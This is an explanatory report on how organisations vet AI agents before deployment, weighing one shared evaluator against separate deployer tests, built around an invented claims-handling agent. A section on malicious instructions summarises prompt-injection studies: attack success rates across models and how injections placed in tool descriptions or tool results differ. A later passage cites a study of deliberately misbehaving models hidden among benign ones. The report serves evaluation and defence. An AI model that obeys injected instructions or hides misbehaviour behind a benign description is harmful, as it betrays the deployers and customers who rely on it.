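# Vetting AI agents before deployment: one evaluator or separate deployer teams

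## What is vetted, who does it, and what can go wrong

Vetting an AI agent means checking whether it meets an organisation's requirements before the organisation puts it to work. When several organisations want to use the same agent, they can share one assessment or each carry out their own. Sharing costs less and allows one well-equipped team to do the work. Separate assessments give each organisation evidence about its own conditions, and one team's mistake need not spread to the rest. No published study appears to compare the two arrangements directly for AI agents, so the case for either rests on probability theory, research into how assessors judge, and experience with shared approval in government and health care.

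### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model with the software, tools, permissions and instructions that let it carry out multi-step tasks. The model generates text, so on its own it can draft a reply to a customer but cannot look up the customer's record or send a payment. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, passes the model's output to other systems, returns the results to the model and determines when a task has ended. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a payment order. Permissions set which records those tools can open and which actions need a person's approval. Instructions are the standing text that describes the job and its rules.

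Official definitions divide the agent similarly. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take discretionary actions. According to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, Singapore's governance framework for agents lists the model and its instructions among the core components. A second Mondaq summary says organisations should set a permission policy for each agent, with limits on its autonomy and tools.

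These parts matter because vetting only the model leaves most of the agent unexamined. In 14 of the 20 deployments that *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied through interviews, the team used an off-the-shelf model without further training. Such an agent differed from others on the same model only in what surrounded the model. Permissions alone can change how much harm a mistake does. One team in the study let its agent read live systems and write bug reports for engineers, but not alter anything. A wrong diagnosis from that agent wastes some of an engineer's time, but it could take a service down if the agent had permission to change live systems. Replacing the model can matter as much. Some teams kept older models running because newer ones broke workflows built around the old model's behaviour.

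### Developer, deployer and evaluator

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent, and the two often come from different firms. The deployer uses the agent in its own operations. An assessor is the person, team or automated judge that rates the agent. A single evaluator is one body whose assessment several deployers rely on. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when a bank builds and tests an agent for its own staff.

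In its framework, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, advises organisations to test agents before deployment for accurate execution, adherence to policy and use of tools. Deployers remain accountable under the framework for what their agents do, so a deployer that hands the testing to someone else would still be responsible for the outcome.

This report uses an invented example throughout, and all its figures are assumptions. A developer offers a claims-handling agent to ten insurers. The agent reads a claim, checks it against the customer's policy, asks for missing documents, pays claims below a set amount and passes the rest to a human claims handler. Each insurer has its own policy wordings, claims database and payment limit. Each must decide whether to deploy the agent, and requires that it handle no more than 2 claims in 100 wrongly.

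### Three ways to organise the work

With a single evaluator, one body tests the claims agent and all ten insurers act on its verdict. That body might be a commercial testing firm, a trade association, a government agency or an independent verification organisation (IVO), which is designated or licensed to check AI systems against set criteria, independently of their makers. Sharing an evaluator can save a lot of money. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues spent months collecting and labelling test data because regulated fields offer little public data. If ten insurers each did this, they would pay for much of the same work ten times. But when they share an evaluator, its mistakes affect all ten.

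Under separate assessment, each insurer's own team tests the agent and decides for itself. The ten verdicts may differ because the agent performs better at some insurers than at others, or because the teams tested and judged it differently, and it is impossible to tell which from the verdicts alone. The main argument for the extra work is that failures vary with the setting. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which includes a readiness checklist for deployers, advises each organisation to identify the failure types of its own field. It suggests, for example, that faulty chains of reasoning may be the main problem in coding but not in checking compliance with a policy. Similarly, one team told Pan and colleagues that a standard benchmark was infeasible because every client had its own tools and localised dialogue. This evidence is expert advice and one team's testimony, and neither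 source measured how many more failures local testing catches.

Ten separate teams will also tend to make the same mistakes if they all rely on the developer's demonstration or the same public benchmark. Statisticians call these correlated errors.

A shared assessment followed by local checks combines the two approaches. The evaluator tests what the ten deployments have in common, such as whether the agent follows a payment limit at all, and each insurer then tests the agent on its own policies and systems. The evaluator has to state the evaluation boundary, meaning the version, configuration, uses and conditions its finding covers. The insurers also have to agree on what a local team may overrule. If a team can reject an agent the evaluator approved but can't approve one it rejected, local checks can catch wrongful approvals, but a wrongly rejected agent stays out of all ten deployments.

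### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A false acceptance means approving an agent that does not meet the requirement, and a false rejection means refusing one that does. An insurer makes a false acceptance if it approves the claims agent when the agent mishandles 6 claims in 100. It makes a false rejection if the true rate is 1 in 100 but it refuses the agent after an unlucky trial.

The same test can produce both false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose an insurer tries the agent on 50 randomly chosen claims and approves it if it gets at most one wrong. If the claims are independent, an agent with a true error rate of 6% passes about 19% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 1% fails about 9% of the time. Requiring a perfect score cuts the false acceptances to about 5% but raises the false rejections to about 39%. Changing the passing score on a 50-claim test reduces one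 kind of error only by increasing the other, so the insurer needs a larger or better test to reduce both.

Insurers tend to discover false acceptances through complaints and wrong payments. False rejections mostly stay hidden because a refused agent never runs. When insurers assess agents separately, one that refused an agent may see it work well at a competitor. This is some evidence that the refusal was a mistake, although the competitor's claims may be easier. If all ten insurers follow one evaluator's refusal, nobody gathers that evidence.

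The right answer can also differ between deployers. The claims agent might meet the 2-in-100 requirement at an insurer that sells simple travel policies but fail it at one with long commercial property contracts. A single yes or no for all ten deployers would then be wrong for at least one of them, however carefully the evaluator worked.

### Reliability and validity

An assessment is reliable to the extent that repeated or independent assessments of the same agent agree. If two assessors reach the same judgment on 48 of 50 claims decisions, their assessment is fairly reliable; agreement on only 30 would be poor. Developers commonly use "reliability" to describe the agent itself, and Pan and colleagues define it as the probability of failure-free operation over a period in a given environment. An assessment of an erratic agent can still be reliable if every assessor finds the agent erratic.

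Validity is how well an assessment predicts the agent's behaviour in use. If the test claims were all typed forms but real customers sent photographs of crumpled receipts, the assessors could agree on all 50 decisions and still give the insurer a poor forecast.

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a check that lost accuracy in a new setting. Its method evaluates agents from their logs, partly by using fixed keyword rules. Between the original agent and a set of 60 Chinese conversations with a general-purpose assistant, one rule's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) fell from 0.94 to 0.75, and its recall (the share of true cases that it flagged) fell from 0.46 to 0.21. A keyword rule always returns the same answer on the same text, so repeating the check would have produced identical results without revealing the drop. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because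 the new sample was small.

A test can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, mostly measure whether an agent can complete realistic work. *READY or Not* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI and two universities, notes that an agent can do well on them and still be unsuitable to deploy. A deployer also needs to know whether the agent can meet the required reliability with an acceptable amount of human oversight and at a tolerable cost. If the claims agent stays within 2 errors in 100 only when a handler rereads every decision, it may save the insurer nothing.

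Nobody can judge how reliable a single evaluator's verdict is without another verdict to compare it with. If ten teams vet the agent separately, any disagreement between them will be visible, but if they agree, they may all be using the same test with poor validity.

### How organisations assess agents in practice

Pan and colleagues give the fullest account of current practice, based on research from April to November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, and analysed the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with a non-agent baseline, such as existing software or people doing the same job, and another 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. Among the interviewed teams, 75% (15 of 20) used no benchmark set, meaning a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on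 user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five teams built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. These sets were hard to reuse in other deployments.

Teams relied mostly on human judgment. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question on methods, 74% used human checks, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules; many combined methods. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review some of its ratings. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learned of errors only late, through financial losses or delays for patients. A claims agent would probably have the same problem, since a wrongly refused claim may lead to a dispute only months later.

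The sample limits what can be concluded from these figures. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and respondents could skip any question. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. A more important limit here is that the respondents build agents, so their answers do not show how an insurer would vet an agent it buys. A team without a benchmark set may also still test a great deal.

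A smaller survey in *AlphaEval* (2026) supports this. It covers 27 of 50 invited AI product companies, all affiliated with one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, nine relied solely on small sets of model answers that staff inspected by hand, and three had structured test sets with automated pipelines. These companies are also developers, and most are young. Deployers may find that such suppliers have few test results of their own to rely on.

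Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat give some evidence about deployers. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of August respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems after automated evaluation, without human review, or were working towards allowing them within a year. The July figure was 75%. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents. The July survey covered 108 enterprises in total, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a digest by the consultancy Renascence.

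The fall from 75% in July to 56% in August is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks. The two waves surveyed separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, so the same organisations did not necessarily answer twice. The August group also included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July). This change in mix does not fully explain the fall, because Plumb notes that the share also fell among people with the final say, from 88% to 61%. Even if both samples had been random, the 19-point gap would have a margin of error of roughly 12 or 13 points either way, and that margin does not account for self-selection. In June the figure was about two-thirds, in a wave of 157 enterprises described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), so the share rose before it fell.

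The headline number also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations that deploy agents said their organisation already allowed unreviewed changes, and 24% said theirs was working towards allowing them. The question was about releasing changes to live systems, a narrower decision than whether to adopt an agent.

A different answer in the August survey is better evidence of false acceptance. In the previous 12 months, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that reached customers. Renascence gives 49% for July and 50% for June, though possibly on a different base. These figures count organisations with at least one failure, so a firm with one bad release in fifty counts the same as a firm whose only release failed. Some failures are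 also not false acceptances, because an agent that is allowed to mishandle 2 claims in 100 will upset some customers even when it meets its requirement.

Failure counts also depend on how closely an organisation monitors its agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of respondents had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent over governance failures, in a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders commissioned by the communications company Sinch. The share was 81% among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch's product chief attributes the difference to better monitoring. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it and Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject. If he is right, a deployer with few recorded failures may have either a good agent or poor monitoring. None of these figures includes agents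 that organisations rejected but that would have met their requirements.

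## What can be tested once and what must be tested in each deployment

An evaluator can test once whatever stays the same when an agent moves from one deployer to the next. For the claims agent, that includes how well the model reads a scanned form and how the developer protects data on its own servers. Each insurer has to test what it adds or changes: its tools, permissions, claims data, customers, reviewers and the other agents it works with. Some properties depend partly on what stays the same and partly on what each insurer changes. Resistance to malicious instructions, for example, depends on the model and on how outside text reaches it.

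### The evaluation boundary

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that an IVO's finding should apply only within a stated evaluation boundary. The evaluator's record would have to cover at least:

- the system, with its version, components and main integrations;
- its purpose, permitted and excluded uses, and operating environment;
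- its users and operators, the people it may affect, and which decisions people make;
- the data, outside tools and systems that influence its results;
- the controls and oversight that the finding covers;
- whatever the evaluator left out, and how that limits the conclusion.

For the claims agent, the record might name one version of the agent, connected to a test database, handling home and motor claims in English, with a claims handler approving every refusal. It would not cover an insurer that wants to use the agent for commercial property claims. The proposal also calls for a new review when the model version or surrounding technology changes. A finding "should not transfer automatically" to a different workflow, customer base, jurisdiction or use, because risk and performance can change with the setting. This is a rule for designing institutions and does not measure how often findings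 fail to carry over.

The word "automatically" in the rule can be read to let an insurer rely on a shared finding if it can explain why its own differences do not matter. A stricter reading would make shared assessment pointless. No two insurers have the same customers or workflow, so all ten would have to start again. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly the first approach. It proposes a standard record for each deployed agent, and distinguishes changes that void the record, changes that require a partial retest and changes that have no effect. A vendor's test can reduce what a deployer still has to show, but cannot replace evidence about the deployment itself. The paper is a working draft and reports no trials of the scheme.

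Failures carry over to other deployments better than passes do. If the agent ignores a payment limit in its standard configuration, all ten insurers have a reason to refuse it or demand a fix. But an agent that respects the limit there might still exceed it once an insurer connects it to a different payment system. The evaluator's test claims, scoring rules and list of known failures can save insurers work even where its scores do not apply. Limits that software enforces are also good candidates for a single test. Hsu and colleagues suggest verifying the limits of an agent-building platform once and applying the finding to every agent built on it. That finding would cover only what the agents cannot do, not how well they do their work, and one breach of the platform's limits would void it for all of them.

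A shared result saves an insurer little testing unless the insurer has good reason to think the shared test resembles its own work. Suppose the evaluator found 10 errors in 1,000 claims, and an insurer wants to be 95% sure that its own error rate is no more than 2%. Before seeing any results, the insurer treats every error rate as equally likely. If it ignores the shared result, it must test 148 of its own claims without finding an error. If it counts each shared claim as a tenth of a local one, it must test 135. If it counts each as half, it must test 22.

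Some uses don't justify an independent assessment. In an example from Kalkar and colleagues, one model screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need an IVO. For low-risk uses, they think the developer's internal tests can be enough.

### The same model in different software

Several recent studies keep the model fixed and change the scaffolding around it, and some report large effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading, using three scaffolds: one alternated between reasoning and acting, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6.

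The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and falls to 14 if those runs count as wrong. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the gap. On the harder questions, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Deployers therefore can't assume that the choice of scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

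The gaps are even larger for coding agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% there in a specialist coding scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one. The results do not show which part of the scaffold made the difference. Customer service is closer to claims handling, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks by 27 points. Each success rate came from only 15 tasks, so the gap is four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise in a single trial at about two tasks.

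Other results are much more stable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three coding scaffolds. For two of the models, only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference in accuracy, of 1.7 points. The third model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two. Kimi K3, one of the two steady models, used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A deployer could therefore get a sound accuracy figure from an evaluator and still face a bill twice as large as it expected. Thirteen trials also failed because the agent and the grading software used different copies of the same component. An evaluator's test system and an insurer's live system could easily differ in a similar way.

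The results may be mixed because a scaffold matters most when it changes the information or tools the model receives. The clearest support for this comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored about 60,000 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered average measured safety by less than a point, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points. The third scaffold split each question into parts, which removed the multiple-choice options from most of the text the model saw and so changed what the test measured.

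Some models' scores also changed a lot in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. On a test of whether models flatter the user, this third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A shared finding that "scaffolds make little difference on average" would be of little help to an insurer choosing a particular agent.

It also matters whether the shared finding is about the model or the complete agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The study used generalizability theory, a statistical method that separates variation in scores by its source. Its reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a ranking reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. The coefficients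 were about 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

Adding tasks does little to improve a ranking of models if the evaluator tries only a few scaffolds. However many tasks it uses, the reliability of the ranking cannot exceed

V(model) / [V(model) + V(fit) / k]

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(fit) is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and k is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, an evaluator with two scaffolds cannot get above 0.67, and one with four cannot get above 0.80. In the leaderboard data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10.

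If the ten insurers buy the complete claims agent, a shared ranking of it against rival agents is therefore fairly likely to hold on similar tasks, but a ranking of models may not hold if each insurer builds its own agent around a recommended model. These estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds. Even if the ranking is reliable, the best agent could still exceed the limit of 2 errors in 100.

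### Malicious instructions and the developer's security

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions to an agent in text that the agent reads as part of its work, such as an email or a document attached to a claim. Some resistance to these attacks comes from the model, and a shared evaluator can measure that part. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so one evaluator could find weaknesses that matter to many deployers. These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed in real use, because participants chose their own targets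 and knew more about each scenario than a real attacker usually would.

A model's resistance to malicious text also depends on where the text enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical malicious text either in the results a tool returned or in the tool's description. Changing the location reversed which model looked safer in 35 of 78 pairs of models. Testing only tool results underestimated the attack success rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points because a few models were far more exposed through tool descriptions.

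The location where a model was more vulnerable varied less across types of work. Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict the riskier location on a fourth, and were right 77% of the time. The evaluator should therefore test all of the claims agent's entry points, and each insurer should check which ones it leaves open and whether it has added others, such as a tool for reading repairers' invoices.

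The review of the developer's security is the easiest part to share. Staff access, encryption and incident handling are mostly the same for every customer, so ten separate reviews would largely collect the same documents. US government agencies already reuse security reviews of cloud services for this reason. Each insurer would still have to check its own account settings. A single evaluator may also get better access to information about how a model was built. Kalkar and colleagues note that deployers rarely have this information, and propose that the law oblige developers to share it with IVOs that evaluate deployed systems.

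### Tools, data, people and other agents

Each insurer connects the agent to its own systems with its own permissions, so a realistic test environment differs from one insurer to the next. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reproduce the real system's tools, safeguards and stored memory, and to use the same access as its users, without affecting live services. A shared evaluator could do this for one typical insurer. To do it for all ten, it would have to copy each insurer's claims system and, in effect, carry out ten local assessments.

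The kinds of input that cause trouble also vary. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information that agents received in two benchmarks and compared the damage for five models. Changes to the written procedures did the most harm in one benchmark, while information missing from the user's request did the most in the other. An evaluator that used only one of these benchmarks would have warned some deployers about the wrong problem.

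Tolerance for different wording also varies by task. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), rephrased instructions barely affected most leading models on a customer-service benchmark but caused marked drops for several models on general-assistant tasks. The paper suggests this is because a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a misreading. If that is right, a shared test of wording may carry over reasonably well to routine claims, but less well to open-ended work such as investigating suspected fraud.

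Human review must be tested in each deployment, even if the software is identical everywhere. An evaluator can check that the approval screen shows the claim, the amount and the reason for the decision, but it can't know whether a busy handler will read them. Hsu and colleagues recommend checking the deployer's logs for how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest planting wrong proposals, blocked before they can take effect, to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest.

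Testing is harder when an agent deals with other organisations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. An insurer can test a chain of agents that it runs itself. But if its claims agent negotiates prices with repair companies' agents, neither the insurer nor the shared evaluator can test the whole exchange alone, so the insurer and the repair companies need to test it jointly under agreed rules. Such tests will probably be noisy. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Hardy's co-authors, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from model to system to several agents adds sources of variation.

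### The Epic sepsis model

The studies above changed software, inputs or tasks on benchmarks, but none followed one agent through several companies. The best-documented case of a shared product performing differently at a new site is the Epic sepsis model, a prediction model used in hospitals. It calculated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the hospital's electronic records. It could alert staff but took no action itself, so it was not an agent.

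Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, developed its sepsis prediction model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it independently at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with whether each patient developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

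The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's documentation reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About one in eight of those stays (843) involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

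The 0.63 is not exactly comparable with Epic's figures, because it counts each hospital stay once and uses only scores from before sepsis began. When Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76. Some of the gap may therefore come from how each side defined and timed the cases, rather than from Michigan's patients. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This objection weakens the criticism of the model, but it also implies that a hospital could not rely on the developer's figures without local work.

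Testing in a single hospital system also can't show how much performance varies between sites. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later examined the model at nine hospitals in one network and found that its performance varied among them. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

### National laboratories or local validation

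Researchers drew two apparently opposite lessons from experience with health AI models. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* that public bodies and companies jointly set up laboratories to test health AI with agreed methods and share the reports. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that good results at one hospital do not establish that a model will work at the next. They concluded that each hospital should test a model on its own data before deployment and keep testing as its patients and practices change.

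Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both papers, so the proposals disagree less than the titles suggest. They are compatible if hospitals use a laboratory's report only to narrow the choice of models and to get methods for the local test, but not if hospitals treat the report as permission to use a model. The difficult case is a small hospital with too few staff or sepsis cases to run its own validation. A laboratory report may be the only independent evidence it can get, yet the laboratory's data may come mostly from large teaching hospitals with different patients.

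Events since then have not settled the matter. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group led by one of Shah's co-authors, published a draft framework for certifying laboratories in 2024. Politico reported in 2025 that the new leadership of the US health department did not support the coalition. In 2024, Epic released free software that helps hospitals use a shared method to test models on their own data, producing results specific to each hospital.

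The idea of designated evaluators has since spread beyond health care. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law from September 2026 that lets organisations qualify as IVOs but does not require anyone to use them. They also warn that US measures focus on the developers of the most advanced models. Evaluators set up with those developers in mind may produce little evidence about how a product performs at a particular hospital or insurer.

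### Dividing the tests of the claims agent

The evidence supports giving the shared evaluator more of the work when the insurers buy the same complete agent, and less when they assemble their own. For the complete claims agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Subject | Shared evaluator tests | Each insurer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reading common forms, letters and photographs; calculating payments under sample policies | Its own policy wordings and types of claim |
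| Software and permissions | Whether payment limits and data restrictions work when switched on | Whether its settings are correct and its live accounts grant no wider access |
| Malicious instructions | Every entry point the product offers | The entry points it leaves open, including any tools it adds |
| Developer's security | Hosting, staff access and incident handling | Its own account settings |
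| Customers | Common languages and document formats | A sample of its own customers' claims |
| Human review | Whether the approval screen shows what a handler needs | Approval logs and planted errors |
| Other agents | Behaviour with a standard test partner | The agents it really meets, jointly with their owners |

An inexpensive check can link the shared test to each insurer's local tests. Before starting on local cases, each insurer runs 100 of the evaluator's standard claims through its own installation. If the agent made errors on 1% of such claims in the shared test, the insurer would expect about one error. If it investigated whenever it saw four or more, it would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time and would catch an installation that had raised the error rate to 6% about 86% of the time. The check would miss smaller changes, and passing it would show only that the installation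 had not badly damaged the abilities measured in the shared test. It would also give the insurers some comparable results. Singapore AISI lists comparing test results for systems in different settings as an unsolved problem.

The insurer then runs the local trial on a random sample of its own claims to find out whether the agent meets the limit of 2 errors in 100. *READY or Not* offers one procedure for this trial.

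Updates make this division of testing more valuable. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the evaluator can rerun the shared tests once for all the insurers, and each insurer can repeat the 100-claim check and retest whatever the new model might affect. If one insurer adds a tool or raises its payment limit, only that insurer needs to retest. An insurer that sells mostly long commercial property contracts would save much less, because it could reuse the security review and the tests of payment limits but would have to assess nearly all claims handling itself.

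## Methods for assessing an agent and choosing among several

A team vetting an agent usually begins with paperwork and ends by letting the agent do real work under supervision. The later methods give evidence closer to the agent's eventual use but cost more, so it makes sense to drop weak candidates early.

### Written requirements

Written requirements define success for every later test. To be testable, a requirement for the claims agent needs more detail than "handles claims accurately." It should specify which claims the agent may handle, what counts as a wrong decision, how many wrong decisions are tolerable, and which errors are unacceptable even once, such as paying a stranger.

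The requirement should also specify whether a correct outcome is enough. If the agent correctly refuses a claim without opening the policy, the insurer may want to count that as a failure, because the next such refusal could be wrong. The definition of success in *READY or Not* can include required steps and evidence as well as the right answer.

In the position paper *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish risk assessment, in which an organisation decides which harms it can accept, from evaluation, which tests whether those harms occur and how often. An organisation that skips the risk assessment has no standard for judging its test results. El Filali and Bedar also warn about vague tasks. If the scoring software expects a file in a folder that the instructions never mentioned, the score partly measures how well the agent guesses. An insurer would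 make the same mistake if it marked the agent down for not requesting a repair estimate that its own procedures do not require.

Many tasks have several acceptable answers, so the tester has no single expected output to compare with the agent's. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this as the test oracle problem. Testers can instead specify properties that every acceptable answer must have. For example, a refusal letter must cite the right policy clause and explain how to appeal, however it is worded.

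People who know the work need a few days to write requirements. The deployer has to do most of it, because only it knows which errors it can tolerate. A shared evaluator can supply a template. If all ten insurers adopt the same definition of a wrong decision, they can compare their results later.

### Document review

Reviewers read the developer's product description, test reports, security certificates and incident records. This takes few resources and, like the security review, is best done by a single evaluator.

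The weakness of relying on documents is that the developer writes most of them. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests ways of choosing language models for a team, shows how little a description may reveal. The researchers mixed up to six models trained to misbehave into a pool of ten, and gave them the same kind of harmless one-line description as the others. A method that selected models by their descriptions avoided the bad ones about as often as random choice did. A vendor's file contains far more than one line, but the extra length doesn't protect the deployer if nobody checks the file against the agent's behaviour.

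Statements of legal compliance can also sound more informative than they are. El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires some model providers to run evaluations using standardised protocols but specifies little about what they should contain. A reviewer who reads that a developer "evaluated the agent" should therefore ask which version the developer tested, who chose the cases, how many there were and how many the agent failed.

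### Public benchmarks

Many benchmark scores are already public, so they offer an inexpensive way to shorten a list of candidates.

The answer key may be wrong, however, which makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. An outside check of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that agents were significantly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that their stated confidence matched their results better.

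Some benchmarks also contain tasks that nobody does at work, and small differences in how the test software formats a question can change a model's score a lot. El Filali and Bedar add that benchmarks become obsolete. They report that Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, considers a benchmark already obsolete if the best model scores 80% at launch. This matters less to an insurer than to researchers tracking progress, because an easy benchmark of genuine claims could still expose an agent that is not good enough.

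A single evaluator can check the answer key once and run every candidate under the same conditions. A deployer that repeated this work would learn little more about its own claims.

### Realistic sample tasks

For a more relevant test, the insurer can run the agent on past claims with known outcomes, using a copy of its own systems. This estimates the error rate the insurer cares about. The main drawback is the time experienced handlers need to establish the right answer for each claim and check the agent's work against it.

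Past claims can mislead if handlers pick the memorable ones, or if the original decisions were wrong. Checking only the final answer can also mislead. According to Huo and colleagues, many failures are visible only in the agent's trajectory, the record of its reasoning steps, tool calls and their results. For example, the claims agent might pay the right amount after opening another customer's file, and the breach would be visible only in the trajectory. Monitoring products already capture these records, but developers rarely turn what they find there into automatic tests. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, privacy and similar qualities.

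El Filali and Bedar think the most important part of evaluation is reading the records by hand and sorting the failures into types. They are sceptical of ready-made scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words that an output shares with a reference text. A letter offering the wrong payment could therefore score well if the rest of its wording was standard.

The deployer should supply the test cases, since it has the claims and knows their outcomes, while a shared evaluator can build the test software for all deployers. Huo and colleagues found no accepted standard for how varied the cases must be, and report that practitioners judge this project by project.

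### Why average accuracy hides inconsistent behaviour

Suppose an insurer runs two agents five times on each of ten claims, and both get 80% of the runs right. Agent A gets eight claims right every time and the other two wrong every time. Agent B gets each claim right in four of its five runs. The insurer may be able to find out what A's two difficult claims have in common and send such claims to a human handler. It can't do that with B, because B might get any claim wrong. A customer who submits the same claim twice might also get two different answers from B.

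*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference as outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Random success also doesn't reliably score zero in a small test. Over five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average.

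Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the paper, which borrows its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Group | Measure | What the tester examines |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of the same task |
| | Choice of actions | How often each type of action occurs in each run |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
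| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes such as renamed data fields |
| | Wording | Accuracy when instructions are rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
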